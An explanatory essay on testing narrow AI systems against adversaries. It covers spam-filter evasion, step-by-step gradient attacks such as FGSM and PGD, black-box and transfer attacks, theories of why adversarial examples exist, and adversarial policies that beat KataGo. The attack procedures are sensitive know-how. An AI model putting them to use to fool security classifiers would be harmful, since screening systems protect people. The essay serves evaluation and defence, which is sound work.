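# Testing narrow AI systems against adversaries before they are used for security

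## Why a good test score says little about resistance to attack

A narrow AI system is a model built and trained for one task, such as finding knives in X-ray images of luggage. Security staff use such systems to screen bags, match faces to passports, filter out malicious software and spot intruders on computer networks. In each case, some people gain if the system errs, and they often control its input, as when a smuggler packs a bag or a spammer writes an email. Security researchers call these people, and programs acting for them, adversaries or attackers. Adversarial testing, also called stress testing, pressure testing or red teaming, differs from the ordinary way of grading a model in that someone tries to make the system fail, as an attacker would.

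Most narrow systems learn from examples. Developers collect training data, such as thousands of X-ray images, each labelled with whether the bag held a knife. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers mostly match the labels. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. A detector reports whether something is present and, in images, usually where it is. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when activity departs from it, which suits settings where examples of wrongdoing are scarce. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes a simple anomaly detector that finds the smallest region containing a fixed percentage of the observed data and treats everything outside it as suspect.

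Before training, developers set aside some of the labelled examples as a held-out test set, to check that the model has not merely memorised its training data. The model's accuracy is the share of these examples it gets right. Accuracy predicts performance on future inputs if those inputs come from the same mix as the test set. Barreno and colleagues call this assumption stationarity, and an attacker has good reason to break it.

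### The argument and a worked example

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a vision system that scans airline luggage while people deliberately search for flaws in it. One of them might find a shape that, when placed beside a pistol in a suitcase, stops the system from recognising the pistol. This was a thought experiment, but researchers have since printed physical objects that fooled X-ray detectors.

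The scanner's score is an average over ordinary bags, but an attacker chooses the bag. The scanner was built for one job, so it has no other knowledge with which to notice that something is off, and nobody searched for a shape that could fool it before it went into service. If all of this holds, the scanner can have an excellent score and still have a weakness that anyone who knows about it can exploit repeatedly. The first two premises are true almost by definition. The other two are empirical, and either can be false. A human officer may look at the same image, or the manufacturer may have paid people to search for the shape.

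Suppose a scanner misses 1 in 1,000 bags containing a knife, with the misses falling at random. A smuggler who knows nothing about the scanner gets through once in 1,000 attempts on average, and has effectively no chance of getting through twenty times in a row. Another smuggler, who has found a way of packing a bag that the scanner always misses, gets through all twenty times. This weakness barely changes the test score, because if that packing turns up by chance in one ordinary bag in a million, it adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to the 0.1% miss rate.

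If each new arrangement has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of going undetected, finding one that works takes 1,000 tries on average. That search is hopeless at a checkpoint, where the first failure means arrest, but easy on a copy of the model running on the attacker's own computer. The example makes the attack look easier than it is in one respect, because real bags tip and turn on the belt, so a packing that works once may not work the next time.

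### Average loss and adversarial loss

Researchers write the same distinction as two formulas. Let x be an input, y its correct label and f(x) the model's answer. A loss function L assigns a number to each answer, higher for worse mistakes. Ordinary training and testing are about the expected loss,

E[L(f(x), y)],

where E stands for the average over inputs and labels as they normally occur. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an adversary alter each input before the model sees it. In slightly simplified notation, the adversarial loss is

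E[max over allowed changes d of L(f(x + d), y)].

The set of allowed changes describes the attacker's power. For images, Mądry and colleagues let every pixel change by a small fixed amount, little enough that a person would see the same picture. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the model get it wrong.

If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the expected loss is the error rate. The adversarial loss is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed change produces an error, and the robust accuracy is the remaining share. If "no change" is allowed, the adversarial loss is at least as large as the expected loss, but nothing in the mathematics limits how much larger it can be.

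In practice, the gap between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy under attack is wide. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 98 image models whose developers had used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. The models averaged 87.49% accuracy on untouched small photographs in ten categories. The average fell to 53.44% under a standard set of attacks that could shift each pixel by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale. The most robust model scored 93.6% on untouched photographs and 75.28% under attack.

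These are hardened models, which someone had tried to protect. Standard attacks of this type almost always succeed against models with ordinary training. Yet the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison scores 99.5% on unaltered photographs, so a buyer who looked only at the usual score would choose it over every hardened model.

Even robust accuracy tends to overstate how well a system resists attack. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that testers usually can't compute the maximum in the formula exactly. Instead, they run a particular attack and record the worst change it finds, so a weak attack makes the measured loss too low, a bias that ordinary test error does not have.

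The adversarial loss is still an average over starting inputs. Uesato and colleagues compare it with the worst-case risk, the highest loss on any input that could occur, and note that a model with a low expected loss may do arbitrarily badly on a given input. The worst case often matters more for a smuggler, who chooses the bag as well as the change to it and needs only one combination that works. A robust accuracy of 75% means that the attack succeeds on about one starting image in four.

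### The spam filters of 2004

Security researchers had measured this effect in spam filters a decade before the baggage scanner appeared in print. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied a common type of filter that weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the weights. Such filters worked well at first, but spammers learned to add words common in legitimate mail and to break up words typical of spam with punctuation.

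Dalvi and colleagues tested a spam filter on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the spam unmodified, the filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones. They then simulated a spammer who knew the filter's weights and could add up to 20 words to each message, and the filter missed all 481 spam messages. The spammer chose the words that the filter treated as the strongest signs of a legitimate message. When the spammer could only replace up to 20 words per message with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

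Overall accuracy hides much of this. It is 96.7% on the untouched mail and falls only to 83.3% when every spam message gets through, because five in six messages were legitimate and the filter still handled those correctly.

Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipated the word-adding spammer. It missed 93 messages and blocked no legitimate mail, roughly matching the original filter's performance before the attack. That result is encouraging, but it came from a simulation in which each side knew a great deal about the other, and the new filter had a correct model of the spammer's strategy. In *Adversarial Learning*, published the following year, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier. But they also gave efficient procedures by which an attacker without that knowledge could learn enough about a filter of this additive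 type to construct attacks on it, and showed on real spam data that the procedures worked.

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning in general could withstand attack, using network intrusion detection as their running example. They distinguished attackers who tamper with the data a system learns from (now called a poisoning attack) from those who leave the training alone and look for inputs the system already gets wrong (an evasion attack). They also pointed out that an attacker may want to cause so many errors, including false alarms, that the operators switch the system off. Even ordinary feedback such as "Request denied" can help a patient attacker learn a little about where the system draws the line between what it accepts and rejects. Barreno and colleagues described the defences they proposed as speculative.

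### Accident, unfamiliar data and attack

A system that checks X-ray images of bags can miss a knife for three reasons, and a test score covers only the first. The first is an accident, which is a mistake on the usual mix of inputs, such as when a knife happens to lie edge-on under a laptop. Engineers estimate how often this happens by testing the system on held-out data. The second is distribution shift, where the system gets a kind of input that was missing from its training data, though nobody meant any harm. This can happen when an airport installs a different X-ray machine. The third is an attack, where someone selects or alters an input because the system gets it wrong.

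Regular retraining is not enough to handle attacks, even though they can look like unfamiliar data to an operator. Dalvi and colleagues explain that methods for tracking changing data allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier, which is how an adversary changes them. When they let a simulated spammer and filter take turns adapting, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Innocent words became suspicious through overuse, the spammer dropped them, and they became innocent again.

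A story about US Marines falls somewhere between unfamiliar data and attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, was developing a system to detect people approaching an infantry squad, under its Squad X programme. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the system's robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one walked up behind the branches of a fir tree.

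The details come from one account, which DARPA's Phil Root gave to the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre for his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). The press reports repeat the book. In Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), a DARPA spokesperson said that the story appeared to refer to an early prototype test and that the next experiment exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment, but gave no figures. A DARPA article from the period, *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019), covers trials with Marines in California but doesn't mention such a game. Scharre cautioned that the episode was no guide to what AI could do in 2023. The episode can serve as an illustration, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often person detectors fail.

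It is still a good illustration. Scharre attributes the failure to distribution shift, since the system had learned from people walking and none of the Marines walked. The Marines had spent six days watching what the system learned from, and they exploited this weakness by deliberately moving in other ways. A held-out test set from the same six days would presumably have contained no somersaults either, so the failure would not have affected the score.

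The giggling box also helps illustrate the premise that a narrow system has nothing else to catch the error. Scharre wrote that a human guard would easily have seen through the trick. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a Belfer Center report for policymakers, explains the problem more generally. A model's only source of knowledge is its dataset, so even one that recognises stop signs almost perfectly has no concept of a sign to fall back on when the patterns it learned are disrupted. The report adds that training data are finite but an attacker can create endless variations, which gives the attacker an inherent advantage.

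But most of those variations are useless to an attacker, because the pistol must still fire and the spam must still sell something. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the spammer stops altering a message when the drawbacks of the changes outweigh the benefit of the deception. A narrow model's lack of a concept of a stop sign also doesn't prove that a broader model would have caught the error.

### Whether anyone looks

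Bostrom and Yudkowsky remarked that robustness against manipulation is an ordinary criterion in information security, "nearly *the* criterion". They said it rarely appeared in machine learning journals, which focused more on topics such as how an algorithm scales to larger parallel systems. This was an impression, not a count. It may have been fair to the journals they had in mind, but the spam research had already appeared at data-mining conferences by then. Their remark no longer describes current research. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) credits the field with a decade of methodology on testing against adversaries who adapt, and Bunzel's full comparison covers 186 hardened models.

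Builders of security systems may not use a method even when one exists. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences, all on using machine learning for problems such as malware and network intrusion. Two reviewers read each paper and found that more than half had, at least partly, an inappropriate threat model, which the study defines as failing to consider attacks on the learning system itself. More than half also relied at least partly on laboratory evaluation without discussing its practical limits. Arp and colleagues chose the papers as representative examples, not at random, and research prototypes are not products. But these were security specialists publishing in the most selective venues of their field, and commercial developers under deadline were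 probably no more careful as a rule.

In one experiment, researchers trained a well-known type of Android malware detector on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese app markets. It reached 99.4% accuracy and caught 96.4% of the malware. When both kinds of app came from Google's store, accuracy fell only to 98.0%, but the share of malware caught fell to 84.6%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the model had partly learned to recognize which store an app came from. No attacker was involved, but an attacker could copy a clue like that into a malicious app, and the model's reliance on it was barely visible in the accuracy figure.

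## How attackers find inputs that a model gets wrong

Someone attacking an image model works much like the simulated spammer who added the most innocent-looking words, but can slightly change all of an image's thousands of pixels. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model that scores an image with a weighted sum.

### Many small changes to a linear score

Let x be a list of n pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let w be the list of weights that the model learned in training. The linear score is

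w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose the model reports a knife whenever the score is above zero, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most e. To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by e and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by e. All the pixels then push the same way, and the score falls by

e(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

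No other change within the limit does better, because each pixel already contributes as much as it can.

If an image has 10,000 pixels, the weights all have size 0.05 (some positive, some negative) and e = 0.01, the attacker can move the score by 0.0005 per pixel, or 5 in total. By comparison, if the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, an image whose pixels are all 0.5 typically scores only about 2.5 above or below zero. Changing each pixel by 0.005, or 1% of its value, is enough to bring that score to zero. Trained models usually score familiar images further from zero, so the attacker may need a somewhat larger e.

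A tester might instead check the same model with random noise, adding or subtracting 0.01 at each pixel with equal probability. Each pixel still moves the score by 0.0005, but these effects mostly cancel. The sum of n independent effects is typically √n times the size of a single one, which here is 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05. The chosen change shifts the score by 5, a hundred times as much, though it changes no pixel by more than the noise does. The tester could try noisy images for years without seeing a shift that large. For random noise to produce one routinely, e would have to be 1, the whole range from black to white.

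In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave this derivation in general form. If the weights have average size m, changing each of n pixels by e can move the score by e·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels even when e stays the same. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Setting e to 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. A change that large is visible, but people can still read the digits.

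Neural networks show the same contrast between chosen and random changes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise to handwritten digits until they were hardly readable, and 51% were still classified correctly. When they used chosen changes with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation, none were. Training on noise doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly altered digits, and these networks still got 86% to 90% of attacked digits wrong, about the same as a network trained without noise. A buyer may learn from a noise test how well a camera works with a dirty lens or a poor sensor, but the test is nearly useless for measuring resistance to attack.

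### Following the gradient

A neural network passes an image through many layers, so an attacker can't read the right signs off a single list of weights. The attacker can instead compute the gradient, which lists how much the loss for a given image would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter, and then adjust the pixels to raise the loss while leaving the network's parameters unchanged. Developers already compute gradients during training to find out how to adjust the parameters to lower the loss.

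Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari, whose group published such an attack in 2013, described it to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM as "fighting machine learning with machine learning". The same year, Szegedy and colleagues used a slower search for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong answer. They found a barely visible change for each image they tried, on every network they studied.

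Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the attack to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

1. Compute the loss for the image and its correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Add e to each pixel whose gradient is positive, and subtract e from each pixel whose gradient is negative.

The attacked image is x + e·sign(∇L), where ∇L is the gradient. For a linear model, this is exactly the best attack described above. With e = 0.25, the attack made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%, so watching for low confidence would not have warned an operator.

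A single step relies on the gradient staying roughly the same along the way. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues made the standard method in 2017, recomputes it as it goes:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the limit e.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
3. Move every pixel a small distance in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel now differs from its original value by more than e, bring it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
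5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. If the model still answers correctly, start again from another random point.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, for example, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran 50 steps, each a quarter of the limit, with five restarts. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as "hairdryer" for a pistol, and lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

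The limit e keeps the change too small to alter the right answer. Researchers commonly set e at 8/255 for small photographs and 4/255 for larger ones. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, mentions other possible limits, on how visible a change is and on whether it alters the meaning of the image.

A limit on pixel changes makes models easy to compare, but it describes few real attackers well. Someone who uploads a photograph to a website can set every pixel. A smuggler can alter only the bag, but may alter it a great deal. Malware authors face a different constraint. Biggio pointed out in Communications of the ACM that the bytes of a program have specific meanings, so nobody can alter them as casually as pixels.

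### Attacking a model from outside

Computing a gradient requires access to the model's parameters, called white-box access. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, or nothing at all, and has to get the same information another way.

An attacker can search for these inputs by querying the model repeatedly. If the system returns a score, the attacker can brighten one pixel, send the image again and note how much the score changes. For the linear model above, 10,001 queries would reveal every weight. Practical attacks need fewer queries because they change many pixels at once. The Square attack, for instance, tries random square-shaped changes. Other methods work even if the system returns only its final decision.

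The other way is a transfer attack. The attacker obtains a substitute model that does the same job, runs a gradient attack on it and then shows the resulting image to the real system. This often works, but not reliably. When Szegedy and colleagues passed attacked digits between six models, the share that fooled the second model ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Some attacked images also fooled networks trained on entirely different examples. An attacker who knows something about the real system, such as the type of network or the source of its training data, can build a closer substitute. Hybrid attacks develop the change to the image on substitutes and then refine it with queries to the real system.

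Researchers have mostly tested both kinds of attack on ordinary models, where they work well. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested whether the attacks also work against models with adversarial training. They ran 13 black-box attacks on two copies of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, using 5,000 photographs and a limit of 4/255. Against the ordinary model, 11 of the 13 attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time, and the three most recent succeeded on 81% to 90% of the images. Against the adversarially trained model, Square did best with 16%, and the three most recent succeeded on about 3% to 4%.

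Doubling the number of queries made little difference. Even with the pixel limit raised to 16/255, only three attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time against standard adversarial training. The strongest models in the study combined adversarial training with far more varied data and larger networks. The Square attack succeeded against these models about 9% of the time, and almost every other attack succeeded less than 2% of the time.

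Attackers can partly overcome this problem by using a hardened substitute. When Djilani and colleagues added hardened models to the set of substitutes used by BASES, a hybrid attack, its success rate against one of the strongest models rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. Averaged over attacks and hardened targets, the gain was about 6 percentage points. Against an ordinary target, the same switch lowered the success rate by 35 points on average, so it helps the attacker to guess correctly whether the target is hardened. Djilani and colleagues also compared gradients across 1,000 images and found that hardened models' gradients line up better with those of other hardened models. This would explain the pattern, because a change that increases the substitute's loss helps the attacker only if it also increases the target's loss.

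This is good news for anyone defending a system that keeps its model secret, but the protection shrinks if a copy of the model leaks or if the attacker can buy the product and take it apart. A standard suite of attacks that uses the model's parameters succeeded 44% of the time against the same kind of adversarially trained ResNet50. Another system, which blended an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one, ranked near the top in resisting that suite. Yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled models with plain adversarial training, probably because the substitute models resembled its ordinary half. The experiments covered only the classification of photographs under small pixel changes. They don't show how well a detector that searches X-ray images for weapons would resist attack, or whether a given manufacturer has used adversarial training at all.

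### Why such inputs exist

More than a decade after the first adversarial examples, researchers have several explanations for why they exist but don't agree on which matters most. The explanations are partly compatible, and each has some evidence to support it.

**Local linearity.** Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the weighted sum above. Designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. In support of this explanation, a single step along the gradient works well as an attack. Purely linear models also have the same weakness, so the complexity of deep networks can't be the only cause. If the explanation were strictly true, an image and its attacked version would lie in a single region where the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that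 they lay in different regions, and that the network bent more along the attack direction than along random ones. This refutes the strict version, but an attack can work without exact linearity if the network's error keeps rising for a short distance.

Recent mathematics supports the looser version for one class of networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks, a common design for images, with random weights and a yes-or-no output given by the sign of a number. Their argument has three parts, each true with high probability:

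- The output for the original image has size at most a, where a is a constant.
- The gradient at that image has length at least C, another constant.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

Following the gradient therefore changes the output by at least 2C/3 per unit of distance, or 4a/3 over the full distance of 2a/C, which is more than enough to flip the sign. With further work, Daniely and Mehalel proved that a single step of comparable length flips the answer with a probability of at least 95%. For typical images the step is tiny, roughly the overall size of the image divided by the square root of the number of input values. This matches the worked example, where each pixel had to change by one part in a hundred. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow much from layer to layer, and smooth building blocks, which excludes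 the popular ReLU type. It also covers only untrained networks, so it shows that the design alone can produce the weakness, but not how much of a trained network's weakness comes from its design.

**Predictive but fragile features.** *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial examples to the data. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly positive, and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A floppy ear is a robust sign of a dog. A faint texture may predict "dog" just as well, but tiny changes can erase it or turn it into the texture of a cat. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so the model learns both kinds.

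In one experiment, they altered a photograph of, say, a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary model classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this to a whole training set and trained a new model on it. Every label in that set looked wrong to a person, yet the new model classified unaltered test photographs well. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that really are associated with cats, so the first model's mistake was not just random. This also explains transfer, since separate models trained on similar data will pick up the same faint patterns.

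In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they mainly contained the features an adversarially trained model uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a model with some resistance to attack, though it is less clear how much. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got a robust accuracy of 2.0% at a limit of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the rebuilt images still contained fragile features.

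Crawford and colleagues also showed that fragile features don't explain every attack. They trained the same network several times from different random starting points and checked whether an attack on one copy also affected the others. Many of the weakest attacks affected only the copy they were made for, and Crawford and colleagues call these bugs. Stronger attacks mostly used features that all the copies shared. When they designed attacks not to transfer, and then slightly cropped, rotated, flipped or recoloured the images, the network classified 86% of them correctly again, whereas it still got 95% wrong with ordinary attacks. A bug would probably be of little use to someone trying to fool a camera while walking past it, because their image changes from frame to frame.

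Two studies from 2025 look for the cause of these errors inside the network. Networks often represent more features than they have internal dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features then can't all be at right angles to each other, so activating one slightly activates others. Ordinary images activate only a few features at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features in a combination that makes the interference add up, much as small pixel changes add up in a linear score.

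Stevinson and colleagues built small networks in which they could control how crowded the features were. None of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded on networks with as many dimensions as classes, while crowded networks were vulnerable in the way the theory predicted. The theory also accounted for how often attacks transferred from one network to another. When the training data left each network free to arrange its features, 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when the data forced nearly the same arrangement on all of them. The theory fit less well in more realistic conditions. In image classifiers with ten categories, the correlation between predicted and actual attack patterns was 0.89 when the researchers limited the last layer to two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. They conclude that this crowding, called superposition, is sufficient for vulnerability, but they do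 not show that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They found that small networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier they could test only the second effect, and only with an indirect measure, so the evidence that superposition is the main cause is still weak.

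**Too little training data** may keep models from learning the right boundaries. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, a 2018 paper by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, argues a version of this. The *RobustBlack* results fit that explanation, since the models with the most varied training data resisted best, although they were also larger and trained for longer. But even if models need more data to become robust, a shortage of data may not be what makes them vulnerable. Szegedy and colleagues already doubted that overfitting was the whole cause, because attacks carried over to networks trained on separate data. The mislabelled-cat experiment supports that doubt, since patterns that predict the labels of new photographs can't be accidents of a small sample. Daniely and Mehalel's networks were vulnerable without having been trained on any data.

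Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, asked how many different images a network confidently calls a cat. Each small photograph they used consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. By one measure, real photographs of a single category vary in only about 10 of these dimensions, while the images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to a category vary in about 3,060. Most of the latter look like static to a person. If the "cat" region fills nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog lies close to it, so a small change is enough to make the network call the dog a cat.

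The theory predicts that more robust networks should have smaller regions, and Salvatore and colleagues found that pattern across 18 networks. Even in the most robust networks, the regions spanned about 250 dimensions. They conclude that nobody can make a network robust without shrinking these regions to something like human size. The evidence for that is suggestive at best, because it is mainly a correlation. Adversarial training could produce both the robustness and the smaller regions without one causing the other.

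They also examined CLIP, a model that learned from a massive dataset to match images with text and can sort pictures into any categories a user types in. The images that CLIP matched strongly with "a photo of a bedroom" filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and so did those it matched strongly with a string of random letters.

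## Whether narrow design is the cause

According to the baggage-scanner argument, the scanner failed because its design was narrow and because nobody had searched for inputs that would fool it. CLIP is a broad model but also has oversized categories, which casts doubt on narrow design as a cause. Many narrow systems have both problems, so a failure in the field rarely shows which one mattered.

Experiments can test whether narrow design is the cause. Researchers can search one narrow system for weaknesses that ordinary use did not reveal. They can also put the same effort into attacking a narrow model and a broad one that do the same job, and compare the results. One of the most thorough searches so far was of KataGo, which plays the board game Go.

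### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They try to enclose territory, and they capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program searches through possible continuations before it plays. It learned by playing against itself and is now far stronger than any human. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one in July 2026, but he had a head start of two stones and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (*受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026).

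Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose KataGo as the target in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* because they expected it to be unusually difficult to exploit. Self-play should have made KataGo hard to exploit, because in every training game it faced an opponent that was trying to win. There are also proofs that idealised versions of self-play end in a strategy no opponent can exploit.

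They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo using only legal moves. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but had no access to its parameters. The training went as follows:

1. The adversary starts with random parameters, which encourages it to explore odd strategies instead of becoming another strong Go player.
2. It plays many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves.
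3. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A program that trains by self-play assumes that its opponent plays as it does.
4. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions of KataGo, and then to opponents that search more deeply.

The first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass when the scoring rules put the adversary ahead, then passed as well, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

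When the researchers repeated the attack on the patched program, the new adversary learned a different strategy, described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the ring can no longer be saved. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

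Training this "cyclic" adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions before each move, but the adversary still won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at that setting. At 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Deeper search helps, but examining 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

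The adversary is a poor Go player that amateurs beat, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A rating that ranks all players on one scale can't represent this cycle, so KataGo's rating didn't show that it was vulnerable.

People can use the method too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose.

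### Why an opponent in training was not enough

KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with it and used it to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness during three years of heavy use. They found both through a deliberate search that took a few thousand GPU-days.

In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the program, with the same blind spots. The program never has to learn to defend a ring of stones if the copy never threatens one. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, though they have not proved it. The adversary also had a different goal, which was only to beat one particular program, so it could play moves that would lose to anyone else.

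Self-play reduces KataGo's average loss over the sort of games it plays against itself. Training against an opponent in this way is not the same as searching for the system's weaknesses. Similarly, a scanner manufacturer's staff might hide knives in awkward places to produce harder training images. This is useful, but the staff are searching for the scanner's weaknesses only if they see which bags it misses and use those to plan the next ones.

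### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it against the cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the hardened versions. Using a slightly different form of the attack, it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

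Tseng and colleagues tested whether a stronger defence would hold. They first attacked KataGo versions from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on attacked positions for more than twice as long. One adversary found an attack that did not involve rings. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones and then needed to capture one back, but Go's ban on repeating an earlier board position blocked the recapture. KataGo's developers added examples of this attack and a newer cyclic attack to its training. Another adversary then beat the updated program with a larger, oblong ring.

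Tseng and colleagues' second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the defending program played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved defender. Examining 256 positions per move, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained with. But the final adversary won most of its games against the final defender when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. To check that the result did not depend on this one line of adversaries, they also trained a new one that had never played the earlier defenders, and it too found a cyclic attack.

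The third defence was to replace the convolutional network used in KataGo, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. With deep search, the program played at the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of their games. After further training, the adversary won 78%.

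The table gives Tseng and colleagues' figures, which include Wang and colleagues' earlier results for comparison. The compute column counts all of an adversary's training, including any carried over from an earlier adversary.

| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's compute as a share of the program's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
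| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (two-stone trick) | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (cyclic attack) | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (cyclic attack) | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds, final adversary | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
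| After nine rounds, final adversary | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds, fresh adversary | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The original attack appears here as 10% of KataGo's compute instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues gave a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The 467% is high partly because the transformer program had only 563 GPU-days of training. Adapting the existing adversary to it took about 409 GPU-days.

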